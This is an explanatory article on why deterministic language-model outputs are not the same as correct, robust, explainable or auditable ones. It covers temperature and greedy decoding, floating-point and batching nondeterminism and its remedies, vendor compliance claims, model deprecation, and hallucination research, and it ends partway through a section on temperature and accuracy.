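# Why deterministic outputs do not make language-model behavior reliable or auditable

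## Four properties that business requirements run together

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Software companies build these models into products that answer customers, summarize documents and carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. Businesses that buy these products often ask for "deterministic and auditable" behavior. In computing, a deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Buyers tend to expect also that the output will be right, that it will stay the same when the input is reworded without changing its meaning, and that someone will be able to find out why the system produced it. A language model can meet one of these expectations while failing another.

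### How a prompt becomes an answer

The program splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It feeds them through a network, which is a very long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on huge amounts of text. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

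The weights stay fixed after training, so *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a fixed function from text to probabilities. If the arithmetic is exact, the same prompt always yields the same probabilities, and chance enters only when the program picks a token.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random that pick is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "Your refund request is" a model gives "denied" a probability of 0.6, "approved" 0.3 and "pending" 0.1. At temperature 1 the program draws from these probabilities as they stand. At any other temperature *T* it first raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the odds to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* shrinks toward zero the front-runner takes everything.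 Temperature zero is thus a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token:

*y*ₜ = argmax_w *p*(*w* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. In theory, this makes the whole answer a fixed function of the prompt, but small arithmetic differences between runs on shared hardware can still change the text.

Many models also write step-by-step text, which researchers call a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. The program produces this text token by token, the same way it produces the answer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the text can affect the result, but it is output and not a log of the software's calculation.

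### Why buyers expect one package

A shop might refund any purchase within 30 days of delivery. In conventional software, a programmer writes that policy as a rule that approves the refund if 30 or fewer days have passed since delivery and denies it otherwise. Anyone who can read code can read the rule. A tester can try day 30 and day 31 and compare the results with the written policy. If a customer asks why the shop refused, the explanation is the rule that ran and the number it compared. The customer's wording hardly affects the result, because the customer enters an order number in a form. The programmer may still have made a mistake, such as writing "less than 30" instead of "30 or less", but a test at day 30 exposes it and one edit corrects it for everybody.

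With software like this, a buyer who asks for determinism gets the other properties with little extra work, so vendors present them together. Backbase's *Why banks need deterministic and agentic workflows running side by side* (2026) defines deterministic AI by its identical outputs and sums up the benefits as "No randomness, full auditability." The vendor's example is a loan system that denies any applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is over the bank's limit. Staff can trace each of that system's decisions to a rule because somebody wrote the limit down where others can read it, and the absence of randomness has little to do with it.

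*Nondeterminism's not the problem* separates the two with a thought experiment about a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. This compiler chooses at random which of the processor's registers will hold each value. Compiling the same source twice produces different machine code, but both versions do what the source code specifies. Programmers can rely on that because the language has a specification (892 pages in Java's case), and any departure from it is a bug that someone can fix. Prompts have no such specification. The essay also describes running a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, twice at temperature zero and twice with a fixed random seed. Each setting produced the same one-sentence story on both runs, but that repeatability is no reason to trust the model's code more. The essay goes too far in calling determinism "completely irrelevant", since exact reruns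 help engineers find faults. Its main point still holds, because a trained network can be as deterministic as the refund rule without containing a line that states the 30-day limit.

Vendors of language-model products nevertheless promise all four properties together. Salesforce, for example, offers a platform for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases and payment systems. In the first few sentences of the product page for *Agent Script*, a scripting language for these agents, Salesforce promises "reliable results", "the certainty of a deterministic system", "auditable, step-by-step control" and consistent outcomes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the language's release that builders use it to define workflows in advance, "such as following refund policies". The promise is reasonable for the steps that a builder writes as rules, but it does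 not carry over to the steps that the script leaves to the model.

Customers complain about problems that determinism alone does not fix. In Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), Salesforce vice president Nancy Xu explained that companies cannot use an agent at scale if it fails to verify a user's identity or follow their processes. Xu added that the new scripting language allows "more determinism and more control". Control addresses the complaint, since an agent that skips the identity check every time is still deterministic. Another Salesforce executive, Sanjna Parulekar, attributed the company's turn toward rule-based automation to the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Lowering the temperature reduces the randomness but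 does not specifically address the ignored instructions.

Researchers can make the same jump. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) studied financial tasks and, in a table for deployment decisions, gave models with 100% consistency across runs "Full" compliance and clearance for all regulated tasks.

Some of the industry keeps the terms distinct. FINOS's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response from a nonprofit group of banks and technology firms to an international consultation, asks regulators to distinguish clearly between explainability, transparency, monitoring, observability and auditability. It also asks them to replace the phrase "chain-of-thought logging" with tracing of decisions and actions, because a model's stated reasoning may not match what it did. IBM's *Why risk should determine your AI architecture* mixes determinism with explainability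 when it demands "deterministic levels of explainability" for high-risk uses. But its sample contract wording separately lists documented data sources, test-retest reliability and explanations tied to the evidence, each of which a buyer could check.

### The four properties defined

Write *f* for the system, *x* for a request and *f*(*x*) for the output.

- **Repeatability:** two runs of *f*(*x*) under the same stated conditions agree. A system that has this fully is deterministic.
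- **Correctness:** *f*(*x*) equals the right answer, as the facts, the rule or the goal of the task determine it.
- **Robustness to wording:** *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) agree whenever *x* and *x′* mean the same thing.
- **Explainability:** people can identify what actually caused *f*(*x*).

Unlike the other three properties, correctness can only be checked against something outside the system, such as a policy, a fact, or a known result. Tests of repeatability and robustness only compare the system's outputs with one another, so no number of reruns can establish that an answer is right.

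"Agree" also has to be defined. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between bitwise determinism, where the whole output is identical to the last bit; distributional reproducibility, where individual outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same; and semantic stability, where the text may change but the meaning or the task outcome stays the same. A buyer who asks for "the same answer" might mean any of these. The usual test for repeatability is identical text. For correctness and robustness, comparing meanings makes more sense, since two good replies to differently worded questions will rarely have identical text.

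A system can have some of these properties without the others. A program that answers "deny" to every refund request is repeatable, robust to wording and completely explainable, but it is wrong about every valid claim. A program that approves a request when the number of characters typed is even is repeatable and easy to explain, but it isn't robust, because deleting a question mark turns an approval into a denial. A model that replies "Yes, you're within the 30 days" on one run and "Your refund is approved" on the next is correct both times without being repeatable. A trained network could get every refund right, in identical words, however the customer asks, and lack only explainability because nobody can work out from its weights how it decides. A program that tosses a coin and records the toss is explainable, but it is neither repeatable nor reliably correct.

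The one exception to this independence is that a system correct on every possible wording of a request would also be robust, because requests with the same meaning have the same right answer. But testers try only some of the wordings, and a perfect score on those doesn't show that the system would be correct on the rest.

Research papers use the names of these properties inconsistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "non-determinism" for how often a model gives different answers to paraphrases of one question, which is a failure of robustness to wording. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) uses "robustness" for stability against randomness in the software, which is much closer to repeatability. Readers who match figures from such papers by label alone will be comparing different properties.

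### An invented refund assistant

In a hypothetical case, a shop replaces its refund form with a chat assistant built on a language model and sets it to greedy decoding. The prompt includes the policy (30 days from delivery), the order record and today's date, March 31. A customer writes, "The kettle I ordered on February 27 came on March 3. Can I get my money back?" March 31 is 28 days after delivery, so the claim is valid. The assistant denies it and says the order is 32 days old, which is past the 30-day limit.

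The shop's engineers run the request a hundred times and get the same denial each time, so the assistant passes the test of repeatability. Then the customer rewords the request: "My kettle came on March 3. I ordered it on February 27. Can I return it for a refund?" This time the assistant approves the return, even though the facts are the same.

The stated reason is plausible but incomplete. It points to an easy mistake, counting from the order date instead of the delivery date. But the order was just as old when the second request succeeded, so its age alone cannot explain the denial. Something about the first wording also mattered. To find out what, the engineers would have to experiment by swapping the dates, removing the order date, and changing one phrase at a time.

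Greedy decoding may even have made things worse for this customer. If the model's odds at the decisive word were those given earlier, 0.6 for "denied" and 0.3 for "approved", then a program drawing at temperature 1 would have approved the claim about three times in ten. Taking the most probable token every time brings that down to zero. (Had "approved" been the front-runner, the same setting would have removed the errors instead.)

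### Reliability and auditability

Buyers' requirements also use two words that combine the basic properties. Reliability means being dependably right across repeated runs, reworded requests and ordinary changes in conditions. A model that repeats the same wrong answer is therefore not reliable, and a model with a good average score can still be unreliable. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports a model's score on the original wording of each question and a strict score, which counts a question only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, scored 52.3% on the original wording and 29.8% on the strict count. The strict score is closer to what a buyer means by reliable, although it covers only changes of wording.

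Exact repetition can also make an unreliable system harder to recognize. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that users are more likely to notice an intermittent mistake than one that recurs every time, which can look like normal behavior. The shop's engineers could easily mistake their hundred identical denials for policy.

A system is auditable if an independent person can establish from retained evidence what it did, on what basis, and whether that met the rules. For a bank, according to Deloitte's *Agentic AI in banking*, the evidence has to cover how decisions were made, who is accountable and which controls applied. Legal requirements vary by sector and country. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) argues that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time, because model outputs vary and running the model again does not reliably show what it did earlier. Such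 a record can be enough even when the result can't be reproduced. With a trustworthy log of the coin-tossing program, an auditor can check every decision the coin led to, although nobody can make it land the same way on request.

### The argument for replacing the language model

The most explicit version of this combined demand is in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a position paper by Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (September 2026). They write that a decision about insurance reserves or capital needs an answer that is correct, will be "the same answer tomorrow", breaks down into its parts, and could be rebuilt by an outsider from the same inputs. That one sentence combines repeatability, something close to explainability, and a good part of auditability. They conclude that language models are the wrong basis for such decisions and propose "Large Quantitative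 Models", trained directly on an organization's own numerical records, with a language model kept only to interpret questions and put results into words. All three list the company Duo Dimensio as an affiliation and have been building systems of this kind for insurance and cybersecurity, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

Under their definitions, a system is reproducible if fixing its input, configuration and release version fixes its output. It has complete lineage if someone can compute, for any output, the set of source records that contributed to it. Attribution methods, by contrast, only estimate what influenced an output. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and it should decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

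Applying the first definition, Vandeventer and colleagues hold that a language model loses reproducibility "by construction" because it samples its output. But greedy decoding turns sampling off, and Joshi and colleagues describe systems with specially written numerical routines that return bit-identical output from run to run. A frozen model on such a system meets the definition. Vandeventer and colleagues partly concede this when they accept that temperature zero gives a deterministic result on a deterministic implementation. They then turn to what they call the more important problem, that a chain of thought is not a faithful trace of the calculation behind the answer. That objection is serious, but it concerns explainability, even though they raise it in a section on reproducibility.

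Their mathematical argument concerns correctness. If a model sees only a verbal description of some data, whatever the description left out is gone for good. Take a question with *m* possible answers, where *m* is more than two, and let *η* be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the right answer once the description is known. Any model working from the description then errs with probability at least

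(*η* − 1) / log₂(*m* − 1).

With 1,025 possible answers and 6 bits of remaining uncertainty, the bound is 5/10, so the model is wrong at least half the time. The bound holds however much internal randomness the model has, even none, so making the model deterministic cannot lower it. But it applies only when data are missing. The paper acknowledges that language models are useful for small, self-contained tasks where the data fit in the prompt. A refund policy and a delivery date fit easily, so lost information cannot explain the shop assistant's mistake.

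The paper cites as evidence a system that detects intruders moving through a computer network. A trained policy used a graph of which machines had logged in to which to choose each investigative step, and a language model only wrote up the result for analysts. On attacks held back for testing, 91% of the policy's alarms were genuine and it caught 87% of the intrusions. The paper attributes the system's auditability to a permanent ledger, which recorded the network state, action, policy version and cited evidence for every decision, and to a rule requiring at least two sources for any verdict. It acknowledges that the system lacks complete lineage because the path from raw login events to decision runs through a trained network.

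## Why the same prompt can return different text, and how to stop it

An engineer can set a model's temperature to zero, send it the same prompt twice and still get two different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness in choosing each token. The text can also change because of rounding in the arithmetic, other customers' traffic on the same server, different hardware, or an update to the model or to the data in the prompt. Engineers know how to remove most of these causes, but the remedies have drawbacks, and a customer who rents a model can apply only some of them.

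### Random draws and seeds

At any temperature above zero, the program picks each token using a pseudorandom number, which a formula computes from a starting value called the seed. With the odds from the refund example, the program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "denied" if it is below 0.6, "approved" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "pending" otherwise. A draw of 0.72 produces "approved". If the engineer fixes the seed, the formula produces 0.72 again on the next run, and the customer gets the same answer even at a high temperature. At temperature zero the program makes no draw, so the seed has no effect.

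Both settings repeat the answer only if the network computes the same probabilities every time. On a busy server it often doesn't.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it has to round its sums. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and loses the other 4 in the same way. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The total depends on the order of addition, and neither result equals the exact sum of 1,008.

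A language model does billions of additions for every token, and servers commonly use short numbers to save memory and time. The popular 16-bit format BF16 keeps between two and three decimal digits, against about seven for the 32-bit format FP32. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what BF16 does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125, so the machine must round anything in between to one end or the other:

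- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 comes to 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 starts with 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, the longer format, both orders give the same result. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last digits in both formats.

### How other customers' requests change the order

Language models usually run on GPUs, chips with many small processors, or cores, that calculate at the same time. The order in which the cores finish normally doesn't affect the calculation that produces a token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time. This counts against the common explanation that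 output varies because the chip adds up the cores' results in whatever order they finish. A server that receives the same full set of requests therefore returns the same full set of answers, but each customer controls only one request in that set, so their answer can still vary with the other requests.

The other requests matter because the server processes several at once, in a batch whose size rises and falls with traffic. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at noon and at three in the morning. No text passes from one customer to another.

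Yuan and colleagues' paper contains the passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of the race explanation. The disagreement does not undermine the paper's measurements, because the researchers varied the batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs, and changing any of these can regroup the sums without a race. They found more variation in the probabilities with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on Nvidia's A100 chip than on its L40S. So an engineer who reruns a case on different machines may get different text even when no other customers are using them.

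### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text. If "denied" has a probability of 0.6 and "approved" has 0.3, an error in the third decimal place doesn't change which is more likely. But it can when two words are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded two runs that produced identical text until one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word, so the runs wrote different words. Each then had a different text to continue, and they diverged from there.

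A longer answer has more places where this can happen. With a hypothetical one-in-10,000 chance of a switch at each token, a 100-token answer would have about a 1% chance of changing, and a 10,000-token chain of thought about 63%. Models trained to write long chains of thought are therefore especially likely to return different text. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely next tokens in these models often have very similar probabilities.

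In a larger test, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference didn't make any response wrong. Later differences split these two groups into the 80 versions.

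### How much the variation matters in tests

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion weights under 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. With greedy decoding, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

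The headline figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the typical swing was about three problems. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Even so, the text diverged on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. This variation matters much less to a company that needs a stable success rate than to one that needs every customer to get the same words.

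When Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled many answers per problem and averaged the scores, the averages still shifted between configurations, generally more in BF16. Taking more samples usually reduced the shift. They recommend that researchers either run a model many times and report the spread, or use FP32 for a single greedy run.

Users of hosted models see variation too. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B) ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

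They measured agreement in two ways: whether all ten runs produced the same text, and whether all ten chose the same option. These measures can differ widely. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option every time on 95.2% of the questions, but did not produce identical text across all ten runs for any question. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the differences, but software that expects a fixed format might fail on some of them.

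On college mathematics questions, the answers themselves changed between runs. Mixtral answered 75% of the questions correctly at least once in ten runs but only 3% correctly every time. No single run scored as low as 3%, so an ordinary accuracy figure would not have revealed this. Instability also compounds when one model's output feeds the next step. Atil and colleagues calculate that a chain of four independent classifiers, each stable 95% of the time, is stable only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

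They could only guess what the providers' servers were doing, so they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs with the usual speed optimizations turned off. Its output was then deterministic. On a hosted service, the same model had not produced identical text across ten runs for any college mathematics question. This difference fits the later explanation from Thinking Machines Lab.

A model's text can vary between runs while its quality stays about the same. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, to write software test cases for 43 requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, and 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs, although the cases themselves could differ.

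### When the model or the data changes

Everything so far concerns one fixed model and one fixed prompt. In a working product neither stays fixed for long.

Providers update models, sometimes without changing the name. A well-known study found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, according to *PromptResponse* (2026). A customer can guard against such changes by pinning, which means requesting a dated version, such as the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5, instead of the general name. Pinning fixes the model's weights but not the system that runs them. OpenAI says it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Providers also make mistakes. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a 2025 incident at Anthropic in which a faulty sampling routine produced odd output only at certain batch sizes. Affected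 customers would have had no reason to connect the odd output with anything in their own systems.

Many products also search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If someone edits a document, or the search returns two equally good matches in the opposite order, the model receives a different prompt even though the user typed the same question. Different tool results also change the prompt. The shop assistant's prompt contains today's date, so an engineer who reruns the kettle request on April 3, 31 days after delivery, should get a denial. That would not mean the assistant had become inconsistent. To repeat a case, the engineer needs the complete prompt the model received, including documents and tool results, not only the customer's message.

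### What the remedies cost

**Batch-invariant computation** removes the effect of traffic. Engineers rewrite the numerical routines to group each sum the same way whatever the batch size. In one step, the usual software might split 1,000 entries into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts under a different load. The rewritten version always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical.

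Deterministic serving is slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, the lab needed 26 seconds to serve 1,000 requests with standard software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving one routine. It had made little effort to optimize the code. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, built on this work to create their own deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites newer designs, including LLM-42 and CoRun, so the slowdown may well be smaller by now.

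Batch invariance does not protect against a change of GPU or software version. **Higher precision** helps because it makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change the outcome of a near tie between tokens. Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and in their test outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. Neither full FP32 nor LayerCast guarantees identical text, so batch invariance is the better choice for exact repeats on one unchanging installation. Higher precision is more useful to a team that has to move between machines.

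Both remedies require control of the server. A customer who rents a model through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a provider, can use only the settings the provider offers, and there are now fewer of them. In its guide to the seed setting, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" and does not guarantee determinism. Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI says outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns that some variation is still "not uncommon" even then. In the developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of the newer one.

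According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026 removes temperature and two related settings, and any request that includes one of them returns an error. Customers on older versions can still set the temperature for some older models, but not for Claude 4.7 or later models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommends guiding the model's behavior through the prompt instead, which may make the answers more uniform but cannot switch off the random draw. A customer using Anthropic's newest models therefore cannot meet a contract that requires "temperature zero".

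**Pinned versions** stop working when the provider retires them. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on November 30, about 14 months after the date in the model's name. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It set shutdown dates of December 11, 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and October 23, 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models that Atil and colleagues tested.

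An examiner who asks in 2028 about a decision from 2026 may well find that the model has been retired and is no longer available through the provider's regular service, even if it still exists. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A company that needs to rerun cases years later would do better to host a model with downloadable weights and keep the weights, the software and suitable hardware, though it would then have to maintain an old system and go without later improvements.

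**A fixed retrieval order** adds little overhead by comparison. Khatchadourian and Franco sort retrieved passages by relevance score, then break ties by section, passage number and position, so that the same search always produces the same prompt. They also record which version of the document collection the system used. They say that greedy decoding alone failed in earlier runs partly because the order of retrieved documents varied. However, they report in an appendix that testing different orders had no effect on consistency at temperature zero, so it is hard to tell how much the sorting contributed. Fixing the order is still sensible, because a changed prompt can't be expected to produce the same answer.

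**Caching** stores the system's first answer and returns it whenever the identical request comes in again, instead of running the model again. This gives perfect repeatability with any model and saves money. But if the first answer is wrong, everyone who sends the same request later gets the same wrong answer. The cache also needs clearing whenever the policy or the customer's record changes, and a request that differs by even a comma runs the model again and may get a different answer.

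### The case for determinism as a compliance requirement

The strongest argument for accepting these drawbacks comes from Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM. Bank examiners may ask about a decision months or years later, and a bank that cannot reproduce it has to explain why. If the outcome depends on how busy the server was, two applicants with identical files can get different answers. Drifting text also costs money, because analysts have to recheck explanations that changed for no reason. Khatchadourian and Franco treat repeatability as a matter of governance and would require it even if some randomness made the model more capable. It is reasonable to want equal treatment for equal cases, though what an auditor can learn from a rerun is a separate question.

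They also set out to show that banks can already meet the requirement. They tested five models on three tasks: using retrieval to answer questions about banks' annual reports, writing SQL database queries, and summarizing client information in a set format. They ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

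| Model | Where it ran | Questions on reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | IBM cloud | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The results show that ordinary small models can repeat their outputs exactly on realistic financial tasks, and that how consistently they do so depends on the task. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still produced identical database queries every time, but only 56.3% of its answers about annual reports matched.

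Khatchadourian and Franco then sort the models into three tiers. A model goes into tier 1 if all its outputs at temperature zero are identical, tier 2 if more than half are, and tier 3 otherwise. The tiers depend on nothing else, yet models in tier 1 are cleared for all the regulated tasks mentioned earlier. They acknowledge that "we measure repeatability, not correctness". Their measure of "factual drift" compares the figures and citations in one run with those in another, not with the annual reports. They do check the totals from database queries against known values, with a tolerance of 5%, but those checks don't affect a model's tier. One test question asks for JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023, and a model that gave the same wrong figure in the same words 16 times would still be in tier 1.

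Sixteen runs are also too few to establish that a model never varies. By the study's calculation, 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 80.6%. Khatchadourian and Franco also varied the load by sending Qwen2.5-7B 1, 4 or 16 requests at a time, and its outputs stayed identical. But the average response time for questions on reports rose from 2.8 to 14.4 seconds, which suggests that many requests were waiting in a queue instead of running together in a larger batch. If so, the test is weak evidence of how the model would behave on a busy shared server.

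Khatchadourian and Franco's weakest conclusion is that larger models are inherently less deterministic. They advise banks to use models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a group that includes IBM's own Granite. But their five models come from five different developers, and only one has more than 100 billion weights. One of the two small models ran on a local machine, and the other four models ran in IBM's cloud, where the study did not control the batches or the hardware. GPT-OSS-120B also differs from the small models in writing a chain of thought before it answers, which gives rounding errors more chances to change the text. On database queries, its consistency was higher at a temperature of 0.2 (31.3%) than at zero (12.5%). With 16 runs, that difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that the temperature setting controlled the model's randomness.

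Other experiments suggest that model size is not the cause. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, accuracy varied by 9.15 points for a model with only 7 billion weights, as few as the smallest of IBM's tier 1 models. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model with 235 billion weights, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B. Khatchadourian and Franco themselves cite that experiment as evidence that determinism is a matter of engineering. A bank that followed their tiers could reject a more accurate model because of a fault in the software that serves it.

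## Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

An engineer who combines greedy decoding with batch-invariant routines can get the same text from a model on every run of the same prompt. That text can still be wrong, because its accuracy depends on how well the model's probabilities match the facts.

### What the probabilities measure

Developers first train a language model by adjusting its weights so that it gives a high probability to the text in a huge collection. Country capitals appear often in such text, so a trained model usually gives the right capital the highest probability. A private person's birthday may appear once or never. The model still gives every date some probability, and one date gets the highest whether or not it is right.

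Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The outputs were July 3, June 15 and January 1. The correct date is in autumn. Anyone who sees all three dates has good reason to distrust them.

Researchers call confident falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of training produces some of them even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof links writing true statements to an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. They mix true statements half and half with random false ones, and treat the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. If the model sorts a share *s* of the statements wrongly, then the share of falsehoods in what it writes is at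 least

2*s* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* and *E* are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small at this stage. For each birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If the training text contains no clue to the date, the model can do little better than guess when sorting true statements from false ones, so *s* is near one half and the bound is near 100%. In a simplified setting, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If one birthday in five appears only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

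Later training and access to search can reduce these errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that they persist partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

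### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding may not return the answer the model would give most often if sampled. Suppose the shop's refund assistant writes a line of reasoning before it decides on the kettle, and the line begins with "Ordered" 40% of the time, "Delivered" 35% and "Today" 25%. Starting from the order date leads to a denial, and the other two openings lead to approval. Sampling would therefore approve the claim 60% of the time. Greedy decoding would always deny it, because "Ordered" is the most likely opening.

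Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete text. If one first token has a probability of 0.6 and is followed by either of two equally likely continuations, each complete text has a probability of 0.3. If the other first token has a probability of 0.4 and is followed by a continuation with a probability of 0.9, that text has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding never produces it, because it picks the more probable first token.

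### What fixing the answer does to 100 cases

A hypothetical set of 100 refund cases, each with two possible answers, illustrates the gains and losses from fixing a model's answers. The model is right 90% of the time on 80 of the cases and 30% of the time on the other 20.

Suppose a program chooses between two answers in each of 100 cases, with a 90% chance of picking the right one in 80 easy cases and a 30% chance in 20 hard ones. If it samples one answer per case, it gets an average of 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3 = 78 right. If it always returns the more frequent answer, it gets all 80 easy cases right and all 20 hard ones wrong. Accuracy rises by two points, but customers with hard cases go from a 30% chance of the right answer to no chance, however often they ask. A test that measures only consistency would miss all 20 errors, because the program gives the same wrong answer every time.

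The small gain in accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Fixing the answer adds an average of 0.1 correct answers per easy case and loses 0.3 per hard case, so it improves accuracy only when easy cases outnumber hard ones by more than three to one. With 60 easy cases and 40 hard ones, sampling would get 66 right on average, while the fixed answers would get 60 right.

Deterministic output also removes a warning sign, because repeated runs on the same case never disagree. If a model with sampled outputs has a 30% chance of answering a hard case correctly, three independent runs are all right with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and all wrong with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. That leaves a 63% chance that some runs are right and others wrong, which would alert a reviewer to the problem.

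Disagreement among three runs is a noisy sign that a case is hard, because three runs also disagree on 27% of the easy cases. A reviewer who checked every disagreement would see about 13 hard cases and 22 easy ones. With ten runs per case, a reviewer who checked only the cases where at least three runs go against the majority would see about 12 hard cases and 6 easy ones.

### Temperature and accuracy in practice

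Experiments with real models also show no single effect of temperature on accuracy. *Control the Temperature* (2025) offers one reason low settings can help. It defines the "sampling risk" at a point in a text as the accuracy of continuing greedily, minus the average accuracy of drawing the next token at random and then continuing greedily. The risk is high where one unlucky token can spoil the answer, as a wrong digit might in a long calculation.

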